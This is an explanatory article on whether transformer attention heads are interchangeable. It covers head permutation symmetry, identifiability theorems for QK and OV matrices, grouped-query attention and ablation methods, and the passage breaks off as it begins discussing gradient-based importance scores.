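# Are attention heads interchangeable or specialised? Head permutation symmetry and the evidence from pruning and ablation

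## What is an attention head, and how does the output projection combine heads?

An attention head is one of several units that run in parallel in an attention layer of a transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models. Each head selects positions in a text and computes a result from the information there, and the layer adds up the results of all its heads. A small language model has about a hundred heads, and a large one has thousands.

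The evidence on whether attention heads are interchangeable or have their own functions seems mixed. A layer computes the same output however its heads are numbered, and experimenters have deleted many heads from trained models with little loss of performance. Yet researchers have also found heads with functions distinct enough to name. Part of the conflict arises because "interchangeable" can refer to three different claims, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of what a head computes.

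### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's width. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation with a width of 512. Current models are often ten or more times as wide.

The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The stack alternates between attention layers, which are the only part of the network that moves information between positions, and feed-forward layers, which process each position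 separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the current position into a score for every possible next token.

### What one head computes

Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head has three matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, each of which shrinks a vector of width $d$ to a much smaller width $d_{\text{head}}$. They produce a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

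The query comes from the position receiving information, and the keys and values come from the positions it might receive it from. The match between the query and each key determines how much of the corresponding value the position receives.

The head measures the match by a dot product, divides by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, and passes the scores through a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one:

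$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

With two positions to choose from, the softmax turns scores of 2 and 0 into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The dot products are divided before the softmax because they tend to be large for long vectors. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores make the softmax hardly respond to small changes, which slows learning. In a model that generates text from left to right, position $i$ may only draw on itself and earlier positions.

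Next the head averages the values with these weights, and a last matrix, $W_O^h$ for head number $h$, expands the average back to the width of the model:

$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O^h\, r_i$$

The layer adds that output to the residual stream at position $i$.

### Where a head reads and what it writes

The four matrices affect the head's computation only through two products. Substituting the definitions into the formulas gives a score between two positions of $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j$, apart from the scaling, and an output of $\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O^h W_V x_j$. The first product, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, is the QK matrix, which determines where the head attends. The second, $W_{OV} = W_O^h W_V$, is the OV matrix, which determines what the head writes from the positions it attends to. Both are $d$ by $d$, but their rank (the number of independent directions they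 can carry) is at most $d_{\text{head}}$, because everything passes through that narrower width.

A head computes where to attend separately from what it writes, and this split causes errors that Elhage and colleagues frequently saw in the weights of very small models with a single attention layer. Suppose one head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at". In both cases it attends from the preposition back to "keep", and what it then writes depends only on "keep". The same head must therefore also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

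Researchers can also test the QK and OV sides of a head separately. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model, completes a sentence that mentions Mary and John and breaks off as John is handing a drink to somebody. Three heads, which they called "name mover heads", seemed to supply the answer, "Mary". On the QK side, these heads placed an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. To test the OV side, Wang and colleagues took the vector at a name's position early in the network, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix, and converted the result to token scores. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

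Many current models use rotary position encoding, which encodes word order by rotating queries and keys through an angle that depends on position. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, writes the QK product with a rotation in the middle that depends on the distance between the two positions. A head in these models therefore has one QK matrix for each distance, but its OV matrix is unchanged.

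### Concatenation is addition

Multiple heads let a layer attend to several positions at once and keep the results separate. A single head produces only one set of weights per position, so it blends information from different positions into one weighted average.

Textbooks and program code usually describe the combination of heads in a way that hides how simple it is. The layer takes the result vectors $r^1, \dots, r^H$ of its $H$ heads, stacks them into one long vector, and multiplies that by one large matrix, the output projection $W_O$. This looks like a step that mixes the heads together. But the first $d_{\text{head}}$ columns of $W_O$ only ever multiply the entries that came from head 1, the next $d_{\text{head}}$ columns only those from head 2, and so on. Cutting $W_O$ into blocks along these lines gives

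$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ \vdots \\ r^H \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & \cdots & W_O^H \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ \vdots \\ r^H \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h\, r^h$$

Stacking the heads' results and multiplying by the output projection gives the same vector as multiplying each result by its head's block of the projection and adding the products. For example, take a model of width 2 with two heads of width 1, whose results are 3 and 5. Let the first head's block be the column $(1, 0)$ and the second's be $(2, 1)$. Stacking and multiplying gives $(1\cdot 3 + 2\cdot 5,\; 0\cdot 3 + 1\cdot 5) = (13, 5)$. Adding head by head gives $3\,(1,0) + 5\,(2,1) = (13, 5)$. Programmers prefer the stacked version because one big matrix multiplication runs faster than many small ones. The sum is better for describing what a head does because it gives each head a separate term.

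GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, in 12 layers of 12. The model is 768 wide and each head is 64 wide, so concatenating the 12 head outputs in a layer gives 768 numbers. Each head has four matrices of 64 by 768, or 196,608 weights, and all the heads together hold about 28 million of the model's 124 million weights. Transformers usually divide their width among the heads this way. The original transformer was 512 wide and had 8 heads of width 64, which together took about as much computation as one head of full width.

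Many layers also add a constant vector, called a bias, to this sum after the output projection, and it belongs to no head. Morrow shows that if the values have biases too, these merge with it, because the attention weights sum to one and a value bias therefore contributes the same amount whatever the head attends to. The layer's behaviour then doesn't reveal how much of the total constant came from which head. Heads in the same layer do not affect one another, but later layers normally rescale the total to a standard size before reading it (layer normalisation). Removing one head's term therefore slightly changes the scale at which later layers read all the others.

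### Heads that share keys and values

Most recent models depart from the design above. When a model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory and loads them again for each new token. With many heads, this loading becomes the bottleneck. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, proposed grouped-query attention to reduce it. The layer keeps its $H$ query heads but divides them into $G$ groups, and the heads in each group share the same keys and values. Setting $G = H$ gives ordinary multi-head attention, while $G = 1$ gives multi-query attention, an older and more drastic scheme. Meta's Llama-2-70B has 64 query heads in 8 groups, so it stores an eighth of the keys and values that ordinary multi-head attention would require.

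How common is this? Raschka, in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, sorts 138 entries in an online gallery of language model designs. Grouped-query attention and its close relatives account for 96 of them, and classic multi-head attention for 4. Another 36 use multi-head latent attention, which compresses keys and values instead of sharing them. (An entry can count under more than one heading, and some model families have many entries.)

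In a grouped layer, the output is still a sum with one term per query head, because each query head keeps its own query matrix and its own block of $W_O$. However, the heads in a group share their key and value matrices. They may attend to different places because their queries differ, but those queries are matched against the same keys, and the resulting attention weights are applied to the same values. An intervention on the shared keys or values therefore cannot target one head. *MetaSteer* (2026), which adapts attention weights to steer a model's behaviour, notes that one change on the key side alters the attention of every head in the group. Deleting a single query head leaves the group's keys and values in place for the other heads.

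Ainslie and colleagues built their grouped models from a finished multi-head model, the largest version of Google's T5. They averaged the key matrices and, separately, the value matrices within each group of heads, then trained the model for another 5% of the original training steps. With eight groups, the average score over seven summarisation, translation and question-answering tasks was 47.1, against 47.2 for the original, and the time per example fell from 1.51 seconds to 0.28. With a single group, the score was 46.6. So a network can do nearly as well without separate keys and values for every head. This doesn't show that the original keys and values were alike, because the further training gave the query heads a chance to adapt.

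### Three senses of "interchangeable"

The layer's output is a sum, so experimenters can remove a head by dropping its term. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, did this by multiplying each term by 1 to keep the head or 0 to remove it. Ablation means replacing a head's output during a run, with zero or another value, to measure the effect. Pruning means removing the head permanently, with or without further training.

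In the simplest sense, heads are interchangeable because they can be *relabelled*, or renumbered, without changing the layer's output. Swapping the two heads of the toy layer, each together with its block of $W_O$, gives $5\,(2,1) + 3\,(1,0)$, which is still $(13, 5)$. Swapping the results but leaving the blocks where they are gives $(11, 3)$. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) describes the first kind of swap as "a relabeling of identical attention heads", where "identical" can only mean identical in shape, since the heads' weights can differ by any amount.

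*Substitution* means that one head can perform another's function. For example, when Wang and colleagues knocked out the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, other heads that do not normally copy the name to the output began to do so. They called these "backup name mover heads".

A head is *dispensable* if the model performs about as well without it. Michel and colleagues call such a head "redundant given the rest of the model". The qualification is needed because two heads may each be dispensable while the other is present, but removing both may still hurt performance.

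Heads may be renumberable, able to do each other's work, or dispensable, and none of these properties implies another. Suppose a layer has two heads, one that attends to the previous word and one that attends to the subject of the sentence, and a task needs both. The heads can be renumbered, but neither can do the other's work or be removed without hurting performance on the task. Conversely, in grouped-query attention, two query heads in different groups may do the same work, or one may do nothing useful, yet they cannot simply be swapped, because each would then be paired with keys and values that its weights do not fit.

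Two heads can be interchangeable even when the model needs both. Suppose two heads have identical weights and each adds 2 to the score of the right answer, while the best wrong answer scores 3. Together they bring the right answer to 4, so the model chooses it. If either head is removed, that score drops to 2 and the model gets the question wrong.

For the reverse case, suppose only one head in a model can complete commands in LaTeX, the typesetting language. The model doesn't need that head on a test made of newspaper articles, so a pruning experiment that used this test would discard it. That result would show that the head is dispensable for newspaper text, but not that another head can complete LaTeX commands.

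## What does reordering the heads leave unchanged, and what can still be identified?

Relabelling is the only one of the three senses of "interchangeable" that researchers can settle without running a model, because it follows from the formula for the layer. The converse question, how much the heads can differ when two sets of weights make a layer compute the same function, is harder. For a single attention layer, the answer is almost complete, and the heads can differ surprisingly little.

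### All of a head's weights move together

For a given input, each head's term in the layer's sum depends only on that head's own QK and OV matrices. The sum comes out the same in any order, so anyone can renumber the heads as long as each head keeps its own weights. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, write this out for an arbitrary reordering $\pi$:

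$$\tilde W_Q^h = W_Q^{\pi(h)}, \quad \tilde W_K^h = W_K^{\pi(h)}, \quad \tilde W_V^h = W_V^{\pi(h)}, \quad \tilde W_O^h = W_O^{\pi(h)}$$

The symmetry depends on the same $\pi$ appearing in all four equations. Suppose two heads of width 1 produce 3 and 5, and their blocks of the output projection are the columns $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, so the layer's output is $(3,10)$. As in the earlier toy layer, swapping the heads together with their blocks leaves this output unchanged, while swapping only the blocks gives $3\,(0,2) + 5\,(1,0) = (5,6)$. Swapping only the query matrices would usually do damage too, because each head would then weight positions using the other head's queries but still copy information with its own value matrix. In code, renumbering the heads means moving whole blocks of columns in the output projection and the matching blocks of rows in the query, key and value matrices in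 the same way.

The 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small have $12!$ orderings, or 479,001,600. Each of the 12 layers can be reordered independently, so the whole network has $(12!)^{12}$, or about $10^{104}$, orderings that compute the same function. (A head can't generally move to another layer, because it would read a different residual stream.) A finding such as "head 6 in layer 9 copies names" therefore holds for one particular file of weights, and the "6" is an arbitrary label. Which slot ends up with which function depends on how training separates heads that start out alike.

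### The freedom inside a head

Reordering is not the only harmless change. Queries and keys affect the output only through their dot products, so doubling every query and halving every key leaves all the scores as they were. More generally, take any invertible matrices $M$ and $N$ of size $d_{\text{head}}$ by $d_{\text{head}}$. Then

$$(M W_Q)^\top (M^{-\top} W_K) = W_Q^\top W_K, \qquad (W_O^h N^{-1})(N W_V) = W_O^h W_V$$

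so the QK and OV matrices stay the same while all four of the head's own matrices change. This is a change of basis: the head's internal vectors carry the same information in different coordinates. A single entry of a query or value vector thus has no fixed meaning, because another choice of $M$ or $N$ would give another entry in its place.

In GPT-2 small, $M$ and $N$ have 4,096 entries each, so a head has 8,192 redundant degrees of freedom among its 196,608 weights, or one in 24. In a single head as wide as the whole model, half of the weights would be redundant in this sense. Narrow heads, with their low-rank QK matrices, therefore leave less freedom in the weights, which Morrow regards as an overlooked effect of splitting attention into heads.

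Some models, such as GPT-2, have a further redundancy because they add a bias to the keys. For a given query, this bias shifts every score by the same amount. Such a shift doesn't change the result of the softmax, so the key bias could take any value without affecting the output.

### What the layer's function fixes

Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* that, under mild conditions, there are no other ways to rearrange the heads without changing the function the network computes. They wanted to build networks that take another network's weights as input and predict, for example, its accuracy. Such a predictor should give the same answer for two sets of weights that compute the same function, so they needed a full list of the weight changes that leave the function unchanged.

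Their first theorem shows that heads with different QK matrices are linearly independent, so they can't cancel each other out on every input. If no two heads in a layer have the same QK matrix, and the layer's output is zero for every input sequence of every length, then every OV matrix in the layer is zero.

The proof uses a very simple kind of input, one token $x$ followed by $L$ copies of another token $y$. At the first position, each head divides its attention between $x$ and the copies of $y$. Leaving out the scaling, the copies together receive the share

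$$w_h = \frac{L}{e^{\,x^\top W_{QK}^h (x-y)} + L}$$

We can write the difference between the two tokens as $x - y = t\,v$, where the direction $v$ is fixed and the size $t$ varies. The share becomes $L/(e^{t s_h} + L)$, an S-shaped curve in $t$ with steepness $s_h = x^\top W_{QK}^h v$. Because the QK matrices differ, we can choose $x$ and $v$ so that every head has a different steepness. A weighted sum of curves with different steepness is zero for all $t$ only if every weight is zero. The OV matrices supply these weights, so they must be zero.

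This argument needs more than one copy of $y$. With a single copy, the curves for steepness $s$ and $-s$ add up to one at every $t$, so two such pairs of heads could cancel each other. This no longer holds with more copies, which is why the proof needs inputs of more than two tokens.

The second theorem applies to two layers that have the same number of heads and compute the same function on all inputs. For the theorem to apply, every QK and OV matrix must have the highest rank that the head width allows, and no two heads in the same layer may have the same QK matrix. Under these conditions, the second layer is the first with its heads reordered and a change of basis inside each head.

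This follows from the first theorem. Subtracting one layer from the other gives a layer that has twice as many heads and always outputs zero. If some QK matrix occurred in only one of the two original layers, the first theorem would force its OV matrix to be zero, which contradicts the rank condition. So every head in one layer has exactly one partner in the other with the same QK matrix, and the partners' OV matrices must then also be equal. The rest follows from standard linear algebra, because two ways of writing a matrix as a product of narrow, full-rank factors differ only by an invertible matrix in the middle.

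Changes of basis cancel in the QK and OV matrices, and renumbering the heads moves each head's two matrices together. The layer's function therefore determines every head's pair of matrices but not the heads' numbering, and in this sense the matrices are *identifiable*. Suppose a layer that meets the conditions has exactly one head that attends to names and copies them. Any other weights of the same shape that meet the conditions and give the same layer function also contain exactly one such head, with the same two matrices. The $10^{104}$ orderings of GPT-2 small all contain the same heads.

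Tran and colleagues interpret their first theorem as showing that "each individual head plays its own unique role", which is too strong if "role" has its usual meaning in research on how models work. The theorem treats two QK matrices as different even if they differ only in the tenth decimal place of one entry. It also covers every possible sequence of vectors, whereas a trained layer receives only vectors that arise from real text. Two heads can therefore be mathematically independent and still do the same thing in practice.

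The theorem rules out *exact* substitution within a layer. If the other heads keep their own QK matrices, they cannot reproduce a missing head's output on all inputs, whatever OV matrices they have. Whether they can come close enough on real text is an empirical question.

Randomly initialised weights satisfy the rank and distinctness conditions with probability one. Pruning a head by setting its OV matrix to zero breaks these conditions. The head then contributes nothing to the layer's output, so its QK matrix can take any value without changing that output.

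### Causal masks and positional encodings

Tran and colleagues proved their theorem for layers in which every position attends to every other and word order plays no part. Models that generate text have a causal mask, which hides later tokens from earlier positions. The proof needs only a short extension to cover these layers. The last position in a causal layer attends to the entire input, so its output is the same with or without the mask. If two causal layers agree on all inputs, their unmasked versions therefore agree at the last position. Without positional encoding, an unmasked layer treats all positions alike, so the unmasked versions agree at every position and the theorem applies.

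Some models, including GPT-2 and the original transformer, encode position by adding a fixed vector to each token's vector before the first layer. This doesn't change the result either. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, point out that the original transformer's sinusoidal encoding only shifts the inputs. The theorem already covers all possible inputs, and shifting them all gives the same set.

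Rotary encoding does change the picture, because it places a rotation between the query and key matrices:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{i-j} W_K\, x_j$$

With rotary encoding, a change of basis on the QK side cancels only if it commutes with the rotation. Rotary encoding rotates the entries of queries and keys in pairs, each pair at its own speed, so the only changes that still cancel are those that rotate and rescale each pair separately. A head of width 64 has 32 pairs with two free parameters each, which gives 64 in total, compared with 4,096 in ordinary attention. Rotary encoding does not restrict changes of basis on the OV side or the reordering of heads. In the 2026 paper, Tran and colleagues prove that a rotary attention layer has no other symmetries, under rank and distinctness conditions much like the earlier ones.

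Rotary encoding therefore makes more of a head identifiable. For example, we can measure how much of a head's score comes from its slowly rotating pairs, whose contribution varies little with distance, and how much comes from the fast ones. In ordinary attention, the share of the score that comes from particular entries of the query is not well defined.

The formulas in the 2026 theorem have no causal mask, and the shortcut above does not work here because a rotary layer doesn't treat all positions alike. For a typical current language model, the changes listed here certainly preserve the layer's function. It is very plausible that no other changes do, but this does not follow from the theorem as it stands.

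### Grouped heads have fewer orderings

In grouped-query attention, a single query head can't leave its group, but whole groups can still trade places, and so can the heads within a group. With 32 query heads in 8 groups of 4, this gives

$$8! \cdot (4!)^8 \approx 4.4 \times 10^{15}$$

orderings per layer. Ordinary attention with 32 heads has $32!$, or about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$. For Llama-2-70B, with its 64 query heads in 8 groups, the number of orderings falls from about $10^{89}$ to about $3 \times 10^{41}$. The loss is confined to the intermediate cases. If all the heads share one set of keys and values, there is only one group and every ordering is available again.

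Grouping also reduces the freedom inside heads. A change of basis in the shared keys has to be undone in the queries of every head in the group, so the group shares one matrix $M$, and likewise one matrix $N$ for the shared values. The QK and OV matrices of each query head remain identifiable under the same conditions as before, because a grouped layer is an ordinary multi-head layer in which some heads have equal key and value matrices. Their queries still differ, which is enough to make their QK matrices distinct.

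### When two heads have the same QK matrix

Identifiability fails if two heads have equal QK matrices. The heads then have the same attention weights on every input, so both OV matrices act on the same weighted average of vectors. Tran and colleagues show that, in this case, the layer's function determines only the sum of the two OV matrices.

A model of width 2 with two heads of width 1 is enough to see the consequences. Suppose the heads have the same QK matrix, and at some position the weighted average of the vectors they attend to is $(6, 2)$. In one version of the layer, the first head copies the first coordinate and the second head copies the second:

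$$(6, 0) + (0, 2) = (6, 2)$$

In another version, the first head writes the average of the two coordinates into both places, while the second writes half their difference into the first place and its negative into the second:

$$(4, 4) + (2, -2) = (6, 2)$$

The two versions give the same output for every input, but their heads do different things and they respond differently to ablation. Removing the first head leaves $(0, 2)$ in one version and $(2, -2)$ in the other. A particular set of weights determines which head copies the first coordinate, but the layer's input-output function does not.

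Head width limits this freedom. The OV matrix of a head of width 1 has rank at most 1, and copying both coordinates takes rank 2, so neither head could do all the copying alone. Two heads of width 64 with the same QK matrix are, in general, equivalent to a single head whose OV side is 128 wide, and every way of dividing that wider head into two heads of width 64 gives the same output.

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, use a related identity in the opposite direction, to split one head into two. For any number $\alpha$,

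$$\text{head}(W_{QK}, W_{OV}) = \text{head}(W_{QK}, \alpha W_{OV}) + \text{head}(W_{QK}, (1-\alpha) W_{OV})$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, one copy of the head contributes 30% of the original head's output and the other contributes 70%. This is called a "semi-permutation" symmetry. An ordinary permutation moves each old head to exactly one new slot, while a semi-permutation can split an old head across several slots, with shares that add up to one. Each slot still receives a share of at most one old head. Splitting a head requires spare slots, so semi-permutations are mainly useful for matching a network to one with more heads.

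Splitting shows that the function alone cannot always determine *how many* heads perform a task. This is consistent with the theorems, because the copies have equal QK matrices and so violate the distinctness condition. The identity also holds when $\alpha$ is not between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 3$, one copy writes three times the original output and the other writes minus twice that output. Their sum equals the original output, but removing the first copy would reverse the sign of the contribution and double its size. An experimenter who ablated the two copies separately would conclude that the layer contains two powerful, opposed heads.

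Exact equality of this kind will hardly ever arise by itself in a trained network; near-equality is more realistic. If two QK matrices are almost the same, the theorem still applies and both OV matrices are identifiable in principle, but different ways of dividing the work between the two heads produce almost the same output.

### Can a head's contribution be recovered from the sum?

Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, argues that individual heads' contributions cannot be recovered once a layer has added up their outputs, because the feed-forward layer that follows receives only the sum. This "head-channel non-identifiability" seems to contradict the points above. For a text of $n$ tokens and a layer with $H$ heads of width $d_{\text{head}}$, Cirrincione puts the ambiguity at $n(H-1)d_{\text{head}}$ numbers. In the base version of BERT,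 a 2018 Google language model with 12 heads of width 64 in each layer, this is 704 numbers per token in each layer.

Cirrincione addresses a different question from the theorems above, namely which head contributed what to the layer's output for *one* input. Tran and colleagues show that the layer's function, meaning its outputs for *all* inputs, determines the weights' QK and OV products. The heads' contributions to a single output can be ambiguous even when the complete function determines these products.

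Even for one input, the claim needs qualifying, because the figure of 704 free choices applies to 12 vectors of length 64 that are added directly to give a fixed total. Eleven of them can be chosen freely, and the total then determines the last. But a layer first multiplies each head's result by its own block of the output projection, and in BERT the 12 blocks form a square 768 by 768 matrix. If that matrix is invertible, anyone who knows it can recover the 12 separate results from the sum.

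The worked example at the start of this section is such a case. Given the output $(3, 10)$ and the blocks $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$, the first head must have produced 3 and the second $10/2 = 5$. If both blocks had been $(1,0)$, the output would have been $(8, 0)$ whether the heads produced 3 and 5 or 4 and 4. So the individual contributions can't be recovered from the sum by someone who doesn't know the output projection, or when the blocks write in overlapping directions.

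The argument is sounder for the feed-forward layer, which receives the heads' sum added to the previous contents of the residual stream. Infinitely many combinations of the two give the same total.

A researcher who has the model's weights and the input can still compute each head's result $r^h$ and multiply it by the head's block to get every term $W_O^h r^h$ exactly. Ablation experiments rely on this, because they change individual terms before the layer adds them up.

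As a partial remedy, Cirrincione proposes an output projection with gates that depend on position, at a cost of less than 1.6% of the projection's parameters. The proposal belongs to a broader argument that various failures of transformers come from symmetries the architecture leaves unbroken. Would such gates break the permutation symmetry? Suppose that each head has a gate $g_h(i)$, which multiplies its term at position $i$:

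$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} g_h(i)\, W_O^h\, r_i^h$$

The output of a layer with gated heads is still a sum over heads, so moving each gate's learned weights along with its head leaves the total unchanged. The head numbers would matter only if the designers fixed different gates for different slots in advance, for example by making slot 1 always favour the beginning of a text.

### From one layer to a whole network

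A whole network has symmetries that a single layer lacks, because one layer can undo what another has done. The most important is a rotation of the residual stream. Many current models normalise the stream with RMSNorm, which rescales each vector to a standard length and changes its direction only through learned scaling factors, which the next matrix can absorb. Li and Shen, building on earlier work, describe how to rotate every vector in the stream by the same orthogonal matrix $G$ and adjust all the matrices that read from the stream or write to it, so that the network's final output does not change. Models with ordinary layer normalisation can be rewritten to have the same symmetry.

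Under such a rotation, a head's OV matrix becomes $G\, W_{OV}\, G^\top$, and its QK matrix changes in the same way. The function of the whole network therefore doesn't determine the entries of these matrices, although the function of each layer does. The rotation preserves how the matrices relate to the vocabulary, because the token vectors rotate too. Wang and colleagues would have found the same token scores in a rotated copy of GPT-2 small when they tested the OV matrices of the name mover heads.

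Rotation and the changes inside each layer may not be the only changes that leave a network's output the same. In January 2026, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues described the identifiability of deep attention networks with a softmax as an open problem in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*. The only result they could cite for deep attention concerned networks with one head per layer and no softmax. They also noted that skip connections, which carry the residual stream past each layer, make identification harder. For instance, a layer that adds nothing to the residual stream could be at any depth without affecting the output.

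Their own theorem assumes identifiability and shows that if a network responds to a mirrored image by mirroring its output, then each layer must have a matching symmetry of its own, which may include a reordering of heads. They looked for this in a small network with eight attention heads, trained to reproduce images. When they mirrored the input, the attention patterns of most heads were approximately mirrored, and the first and fifth heads also exchanged patterns with each other. In this single, qualitative example, those two heads perform distinct, mirror-image functions, and mirroring the input has the same effect as swapping their numbers.

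In June 2026, Tran and colleagues still knew of no complete account of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model. Two later papers have made progress. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) covers networks with several layers and several heads, but without feed-forward layers or normalisation. It shows that a finite set of test inputs is enough to determine the function such a network computes. For a softmax attention block, the number of inputs needed grows only in proportion to the model's width times its number of heads. The function does not determine the weights, however, because a symmetry changes the weights while leaving the function the same.

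*Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) closes that gap for deep softmax networks with one head per layer and no masks, skip connections or feed-forward layers. For almost all weights, the function of such a network determines the product of all its value matrices and the QK matrix of every layer, expressed in the coordinates of the input. It does not determine the individual value matrices, because the next layer can undo a change of basis made in the one before it.

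The proof uses input tokens that differ only by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The first layer shifts the average of the tokens by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ and shrinks the differences between them to the order of $\varepsilon^3$. The second layer receives these smaller differences, so it shifts the average by only about $\varepsilon^6$, and the third by about $\varepsilon^{18}$. Because these effects differ so much in size, Konda can recover the first layer from the largest one, subtract everything that layer contributes, and continue with the next.

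The same argument shows that this kind of identification can be fragile. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the third layer's effect is around $10^{-18}$. In a numerical test on a two-layer network, Konda treated every weight as known except one number in the last layer and estimated that number from a noisy output. The typical error was 0.5% with noise of about $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$, and 131% with noise a thousand times larger, which is still tiny. Identification also fails completely for some exceptional weights. If a layer's QK matrix is zero, for example, every position takes the same plain average of all the tokens. The tokens then become identical, so the QK matrices of all later layers have no effect.

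Skip connections counteract this loss of differences between tokens, so the numbers may not hold for ordinary transformers. Konda leaves skip connections, masks and multiple heads to future work, so the problem that Shahverdi and colleagues described in January is still open for the networks people use.

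## How is the importance of a head measured?

Experimenters measure a head's importance by changing its output and recording how the model's predictions change, or by estimating the effect without making the change. The size of the head's term in the layer's sum doesn't show how much the model depends on the head, because a small term may affect later layers more than a large one. There are several methods of measuring importance, and they can rank the same heads quite differently.

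### What to put in a head's place

The most direct method is ablation, which replaces a head's output and measures the head's importance by how much the model's loss rises. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the right tokens. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the head's average output over many texts, and resample ablation with the head's output on another text chosen at random.

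The choice can matter a lot. Suppose a head writes a single number, a constant 5 plus a signal of +1 or −1 that depends on the text, so that it writes 6 half the time and 4 the other half. Suppose also that the loss rises by the square of any change to this number.

| Ablation | Replacement | Size of the change | Average rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 or 4 | (36 + 16) / 2 = 26 |
| Mean | 5 | 1 | 1 |
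| Resample | 6 or 4 at random | 0 or 2 | (0 + 4) / 2 = 2 |

Zero ablation of the head raises the loss by 26, while mean ablation raises it by 1. The constant accounts for 25 of the 26. It doesn't depend on the text, and the layer's bias could supply it just as well, so pruning the head and adding 5 to the bias raises the loss by only 1. Zero ablation thus measures how much the loss rises when a head's term is deleted without compensation, while mean ablation measures how much the head's information about the text lowers the loss.

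Mean ablation has a weakness of its own. This head never writes a 5, and later layers may handle badly a value that did not occur in training. Resampling inserts only values that the head does produce, but they may be wrong for the current text. Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two kinds of damage in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. "Deletion" is the loss of information about the text, and "spoofing" is the harm done by a misleading replacement. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest loss. In the example above, that constant is the mean.

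Li and Janson tested this "optimal ablation" on GPT-2 small, using the task where the model completes a sentence with the right name. For the median component (a head or a feed-forward layer), optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage under the usual methods therefore came from the replacement value, not from the missing information.

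Counterfactual ablation takes the replacement from a nearly identical prompt with different names. The rank correlation with its results (1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated) was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

The choice between zero and mean ablation may matter less for heads with large effects. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the five most important heads for school mathematics problems from Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on them by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Removing five random heads lowered it by 6%. But in preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of models trained to reason, mean ablation hardly distinguished between two groups of heads, since removing either lowered the score from about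 60 to about 50. The study therefore used zero ablation and interpreted large effects only as evidence of what happens when a head's whole contribution is removed.

Ablating a head also changes what later heads attend to. To exclude this effect, *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) records all the attention weights in a normal run and reuses them in the ablated run, so the ablation can affect later heads only through their values. Its results were similar to those of ordinary zero ablation.

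### Ablations that remove the wrong thing

An ablation has to act on the head's result before the output projection, or on the head's own term after it. In the earlier toy layer, the heads produce 3 and 5 and write in the directions $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$, for a total of $(13,5)$. Removing the first head leaves $(10,5)$. Setting the first entry of the total to zero instead leaves $(0,5)$, deleting the first head's contribution and most of the second's.

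Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code for GPT-2 small and measured its consequences. The model had to continue a repeated sequence of four words, such as "w1 w2 w3 w4. w1 w2 w3". Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the faulty and correct methods had a correlation of 0.057, and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads.

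How important a head appears also depends on how performance is scored. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying problems right and none of a set of simple additions. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so every head would have looked unimportant for the additions. Huang instead used the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, which can fall even when accuracy is already zero.

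With the correct method, the ranking of heads was stable: when Huang computed it on two halves of the copying problems, the rank correlation was 0.974. Removing the five heads that ranked highest on the first half lowered the log-probability on the second half by an average of 0.41, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for random heads from the same layers. Removing them also hurt the additions, and in a larger rerun their effect was not clearly more specific to copying than that of random heads (p = 0.27). A large ablation effect shows that a task depends on a head, but the head may do something that many tasks depend on.

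### The gradient score

Ablating heads one at a time takes at least one run per head for every batch of text, or at least 5,120 runs per batch for Llama-3.1-70B. Michel and colleagues therefore computed a score for every head in a single forward and backward pass.

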